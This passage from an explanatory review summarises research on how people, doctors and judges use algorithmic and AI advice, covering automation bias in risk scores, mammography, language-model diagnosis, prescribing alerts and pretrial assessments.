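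The tool was only modestly accurate. Given one defendant who would cause trouble and one who would not, it ranked the first as riskier about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Green and Chen built it to resemble tools in use, and its accuracy was similar to that of those tools. A person could in principle improve a good deal on the forecasts of a tool this weak, but these participants made them less accurate.

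Participants were also poor judges of their own performance. Higher reported confidence tended to go with lower rewards. If people cannot tell when they are doing well, they have little basis for deciding when to overrule a score.

Green and Chen also measured how much the score influenced predictions about each defendant. They took the difference between the average predictions with and without the score and divided it by the difference between the score and the average prediction without it. This is like the weight of advice, but it compares two groups' average predictions instead of one person's first and final estimates.

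When the risk score was higher than the unaided estimates, people gave it more weight for black defendants (an influence of 0.68) than for white defendants (0.54), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When the score was lower, its influence was about 0.6 for both groups.

The practical effect was smaller than one might expect from those figures. Where the score raised estimates, the average increase was 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. That difference was not statistically significant when calculated defendant by defendant, but it was when Green and Chen counted every prediction separately.

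Participants also went above the score more often for black defendants, 30% of the time against 22%. Race did not significantly predict these departures once the analysis included the defendants' records. Participants seem to have reacted to facts such as earlier convictions, which were already reflected in the score and were more common among the black defendants. Counting these facts twice raises predictions for black defendants more often, even if a participant ignores race.

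None of this shows what a judge would do, since judges have training and far more information about each case.

### Changing the presentation, and what it changes

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tested whether people would use a score better if it were presented differently. They tried several forms, with 1,156 people predicting defendants' behaviour and 732 predicting whether borrowers would fail to repay loans. Each person judged 40 cases.

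| Condition | Average reward, defendants | Average reward, loans |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score shown | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own prediction first, then score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Score, then outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Risk assessment alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Predicting before seeing the algorithm's score worked best, which adds to the evidence for deciding before seeing advice. Part of the benefit came from practice. Even before people saw the score for a case, their predictions were better than those of people who never saw scores, apparently because the scores on earlier cases had taught them what a sensible estimate looked like.

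Surprisingly, telling participants the outcome of each case made their predictions worse. An outcome is always yes or no, and after seeing the first one, many participants began answering 0% or 100%, which greatly reduces the Brier reward when the answer is wrong. Explaining the algorithm's score or filling it in as the default answer did not produce significantly different results from simply showing it.

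People did not reliably learn when to trust the tool with any of the formats. There were ten combinations, from five ways of showing the score and two kinds of case. In only one, people relied on the tool more when it was more accurate. In three, they relied on it less when it was more accurate, and in the other six there was no clear relationship. Most participants never learned any outcomes, so they had little information for judging the tool's accuracy.

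Better predictions may not lead to better decisions either. A judge must weigh the risk of releasing a defendant against the defendant's liberty, and a public lender must weigh the risk of default against the aim of helping poorer applicants. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked whether seeing a risk score changes how people weigh these concerns.

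Researchers randomly assigned 2,140 members of the public either to predict risks or to make decisions, with or without an algorithm's score. They gave the two tasks to different people because estimating a risk before deciding would itself draw attention to risk. They then used the predictors' average estimate for each case as a proxy for what the deciders believed.

In the loan task, seeing the score lowered people's average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made their predictions more accurate. The rejection rate hardly changed, going from 22.1% to 23.1%, although lower risk estimates would be expected to lead to more approvals. At the same estimated risk of 30%, people without the score rejected about 9% of applicants, while people with it rejected about 19%.

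In decisions about defendants, the score led people to give more weight to risk. It lowered the chance of detention by about 6 percentage points at an estimated risk of 30% and raised it by about 9 points at 60%. In simulations based on these results, the change in how people weighed risk reduced detention overall but widened the gap between black and white defendants by 1.9 percentage points.

Green and Chen conclude that the scores made people care more about risk. The loan result may have a simpler explanation. People who say "38%" without help may mean only that an applicant seems middling, and after seeing the score they may learn to write "24%" for the same impression. Their estimates would then fall while their decisions stayed the same, so they would look more cautious without having changed their priorities. This explanation is harder to apply to the steeper response to defendants.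 Under either explanation, more accurate estimates did not lead directly to the decisions one would expect from them.

### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

In the risk experiments, people who saw the score did better than people who didn't, but worse than the score alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found the same pattern across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

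People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large difference, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure slightly overstates the shortfall, because the higher of two measured scores is often higher partly by luck, but it is still the comparison that matters to someone who could use either alone.

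People and the AI together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI to begin with, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

In one of the experiments, an AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. This is plausible and would explain why the participants in the risk experiments, who were weak predictors, made poor use of the score.

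Results also varied by task. When people chose among fixed options, human-AI combinations performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, combinations did 0.19 standard deviations better than that benchmark, though the gain could be due to chance. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

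Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI, which produces text and images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review for generative systems, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but they performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

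Better AI has therefore not removed the shortfall, and could enlarge it if combinations of people and AI still lose most where the AI is stronger than the person. Results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations from the AI were also linked to better results, but only in the form of larger gains over people working alone. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between the experiments may explain the results. The automated method may also have introduced errors, since the authors checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

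Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis, about 9%, include a measurement of how well the AI did alone. The rest can show whether people did better with the AI's help, but not whether their involvement improved on the AI's own performance.

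## What happens when doctors and judges use algorithmic advice?

Unlike most people in the forecasting experiments, doctors and judges have years of practice, and their mistakes can damage someone's health or take away their liberty. Much of the medical evidence comes from breast screening, where researchers can later check which women had cancer.

### Cancers the computer left unmarked

In breast screening, specialist readers examine X-ray images called mammograms and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. Some use software that marks suspicious areas, but the reader must still judge whether a marked area looks like cancer.

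In a British trial of a computer aid for reading mammograms, 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without the aid, and on average it made no significant difference. The aid missed only about 16 cancers, too few to show how readers respond to a miss. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used 60 new cases, including 30 cancers. The aid had missed 20 of these cancers, marking only the wrong places on 11 and nothing on nine. Twenty readers using the aid recalled so few of the patients with cancer for further tests that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without it.

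| Cases | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers left unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

Readers without the aid recalled 46% of the unmarked cancers, and readers with it recalled 21%. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the images. When those six are excluded, the rates for unmarked cancers are 54% without the aid and 33% with it.

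The second group was not originally planned, so the researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random. The unaided readers recalled more women of every kind, including healthy ones, so they may have been more willing to recall women in general. That could explain part of the gap, but the gap was much wider for unmarked cancers than for correctly marked ones. Better qualifications probably don't explain it, since only six of the 19 unaided readers were radiologists, compared with 12 of the 20 aided readers.

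The aided readers had all taken part in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers. The new set contained nine, and nobody warned them. Since the aid also marked many healthy images, an unmarked image was a fairly good sign that a woman was healthy. Readers may have searched unmarked images less carefully. They may also have noticed something doubtful and taken the absence of a mark as reassurance, although the aid was not designed for that judgement. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the aid this way could be rational.

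Wrong advice can also overturn a decision that was already correct. Goddard (2012) systematically reviewed the healthcare evidence in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, and also published this work with Roudsari and Wyatt that year. In four controlled studies, three of them about reading heart tracings, clinicians made the wrong decision 54% of the time with wrong advice and 42% of the time without advice. After weighting the studies, wrong advice increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

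Four other studies recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a computer. In 6% to 11% of cases, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one. These are shares of all cases, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must have been higher. The studies also recorded improvements. In one, by Friedman and colleagues, clinicians changed their diagnosis from wrong to right in 12% of cases and from right to wrong in 6%. Few of the studies Goddard reviewed reported how accurate the aid was, which makes their results hard to compare.

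### Radiologists and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

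| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the gap between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. It doesn't show how far the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy compared with working unaided.

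Planting errors lets researchers observe in an afternoon what might take years to observe in a clinic. But the harm an aid does in practice depends on two quantities:

extra errors per case = share of cases with wrong advice × (error rate with wrong advice − error rate without advice)

The experimenter chooses how often the advice is wrong, which was 30% of the time in Dratsch's test. This kind of study therefore can't measure how often wrong advice harms patients.

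An experiment that plants wrong advice can estimate how often doctors err when they receive it, but that rate may differ in a clinic. Doctors may check an aid less carefully there, since they will seldom see it fail. A real AI's mistakes may fall on difficult images that the doctor would have misjudged anyway, whereas an experimenter can attach a wrong suggestion to an easy one. Doctors may also be less careful in an experiment because no patient can be harmed. These differences can make planted errors look either more or less dangerous than real ones.

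Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, came closer to practice by using the output of a commercial AI. Ten readers from England's national breast screening programme judged 60 cases without the AI and then, six weeks later, with it. Of the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the median share readers detected fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer pauses in their gaze on these images, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47.

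This repeats Alberdi's main result with the same readers in both conditions, so a difference between groups cannot explain it. All of them read the images without the AI first, but a second look should, if anything, have helped. However, the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases because the researchers deliberately included many cases it had misread. Hall (2026) also reports, in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, that the readers had little experience working with AI.

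These readers did better with the AI even when it raised false alarms. Of the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, they correctly cleared a median of 39% with the AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose images the AI had marked in three places, with suspicion scores of 35% at most. Six of the ten readers would have recalled her without the AI, but only two with it. The low scores may have reassured them, and each mark gave them a specific spot to check.

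### Doctors with a language model

A language model can produce a diagnosis with a fluent argument for it, which is harder to check than a mark on an X-ray. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of what happens when the model's diagnosis is wrong. The trial involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

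Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Specialists who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the doctor's reasoning, including the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

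Doctors who saw the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw the altered ones scored 73.3%. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases that the researchers did not alter. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 23 percentage points and the share of correct first choices by about 29.

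Everyone in the trial had AI training and access to the model, so the trial does not show whether the training helped or whether flawed advice made doctors perform worse than no advice. Other experiments suggest that it can. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy well below its unaided level.

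Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that is usually right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose complex written cases using either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. They compared both groups with GPT-4 alone.

| Who diagnosed | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual sources | 74% |
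| Doctors with usual sources and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The two-point difference between the groups of doctors could easily be due to chance, and the data rule out a benefit of more than about eight points. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, so doctors who had copied its answers would have scored much higher. The researchers suggested that the doctors may have asked it poor questions, held on to their first impressions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted them, but did not test these explanations.

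The trial used only six cases and a model that is now old. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions a later randomised trial of GPT-4, which found a modest improvement when doctors received information about the patient in stages. But a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, quoted by Medical Economics, concluded that doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found more generally that people working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better at the task than they are.

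There are fewer results from working clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists received a language model's assessment of the patient. A statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish their notes from those of specialists who received no assessment, so they do not seem to have copied the model's assessments wholesale. This is weaker evidence of whether they caught the model's mistakes, since a doctor can adopt one wrong suggestion without changing the notes much overall.

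### Screening more than 100,000 women

The strongest evidence that AI can help comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two people read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. The AI determined how many people read each mammogram and helped them read it. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader.

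Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis, summarises the results for 105,934 women.

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

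The AI group also needed 44% less reading work. The second row of the table matters because finding more cancers at screening would be less impressive if more were also found afterwards. The trial showed that this figure was not meaningfully worse with AI, though the apparent improvement could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

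Results from routine use are consistent with this. In a German study of 463,094 women, screening with AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share. The study was not randomised, so the women and radiologists in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

MASAI's results are for the AI and the readers working together, so they don't show how often the readers corrected the AI. A 2026 study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, gives an idea of how often such software is wrong on its own. It compared a different system, made by Google, with the first human reader on 115,973 mammograms from the British health service and followed the women for 39 months. The AI missed 46% of the cancers found in that time, and the human reader missed 56%. The AI wrongly flagged 5.7% of women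 without cancer, compared with 4.8% for the human. Many of the missed cancers may have been too small to see on the original mammogram, so the miss rates don't measure carelessness.

### How the average improves while errors get through

Prescribing software, like the aid in the flight simulator, can help on average even if people seldom catch its mistakes. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 senior medical students prescribe drugs for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list included one drug dangerous for that patient. Sometimes the software flagged the dangerous drug, sometimes it flagged a safe drug instead, and sometimes it gave no alerts and the students knew it was not checking. They could always look drugs up in a reference, and the researchers had told them to use it to check the alerts.

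Without alerts, students missed 49% of the dangerous prescriptions. They missed 8% with correct alerts and 78% when the software flagged the wrong drug. When it flagged the wrong drug, they also withheld the safe drug 64% of the time, compared with 7% without alerts.

Suppose the software flags the right drug for 950 patients out of 1,000 and the wrong one for the other 50, and that students behave as they did in the experiment. They would miss 491 dangerous prescriptions on their own and about 118 with the software, 79 among the 950 and 39 among the 50. The software would prevent about 370 errors, but a third of the remaining errors would come from the 5% of cases in which it flagged the wrong drug. Students working alone would have missed only about 25 of those 50, so the software would leave about 14 patients worse off.

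Average results can hide harm to some patients. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) re-examined the British mammography trial and found that the aid had reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on others. They point out that an aid can shift risk between patients. For example, if it tends to miss cancers in one age group, women of that age may be worse off even though women in general are better off.

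Doctors also can't easily tell from experience whether an aid is good enough to help. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance to notice the overall pattern.

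### Do doctors lose skill?

Using an aid may also affect how well doctors work without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI that highlights possible growths helps doctors find them. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

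In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

The doctors may have come to depend on the highlighting, but a comparison of two periods cannot establish that. The patients may have differed, especially since someone had to decide who would be examined with AI. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, replied that the centres' total colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so fatigue could explain the drop. Budzyń's team still found a decline after adjusting for some differences between patients, but three months is too short to show whether it lasted. Sánchez treats the finding as an early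 warning that needs confirmation, which seems right.

### Judges and pretrial scores

In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The tool recommended release without money bail (a payment held as security) for 90% of defendants. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that such releases rose only marginally, to 35%, and then fell back. Even at the peak, judges must have rejected at least 61% of these recommendations ((90 − 35) ÷ 90).

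A change over time can have several causes, but a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised whether a judge received a risk assessment called the Public Safety Assessment. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. Here too, providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants went on to do. There were hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men.

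In a further analysis of the trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following it automatically would generally have led to worse decisions than the judge's own. In Green and Chen's online experiments, by contrast, members of the public did worse than the score alone. Judges' departures from the score may have done less harm because judges see more of the case than the score takes into account.

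Judges therefore seem more likely than clinicians to reject algorithmic advice, but part of the difference comes from how researchers measured it. Experiments with clinicians focus on cases in which the advice is wrong, so they mainly detect overreliance. The Kentucky figures include every rejected recommendation, whether or not the judge was right to reject it. In Goh's trial, doctors looked more like judges, gaining almost nothing from a model that outscored them.

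An experiment described by Sánchez suggests that doctors are susceptible to advice in general, not just advice from machines. The same wrong advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Inexperience explains some of the errors in Dratsch's study, but not those of the most experienced radiologists. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

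The best-tested explanation for how judges use algorithmic advice is that they want to avoid blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public anger, while few people will ever learn that a detained defendant would have caused no trouble. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) compared Kentucky cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with similar cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions considerably more common in borderline cases. Albright argues that the recommendations protected judges from blame if a release went badly. This would explain why a recommendation can influence a judge who learns nothing new from it, but not why Kentucky's judges still rejected so many.

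None of these studies gave judges and clinicians comparable tasks, so the difference between the professions remains largely unexplained. It may come from their incentives, the quality of the advice they receive, or how easily each group can check that advice.
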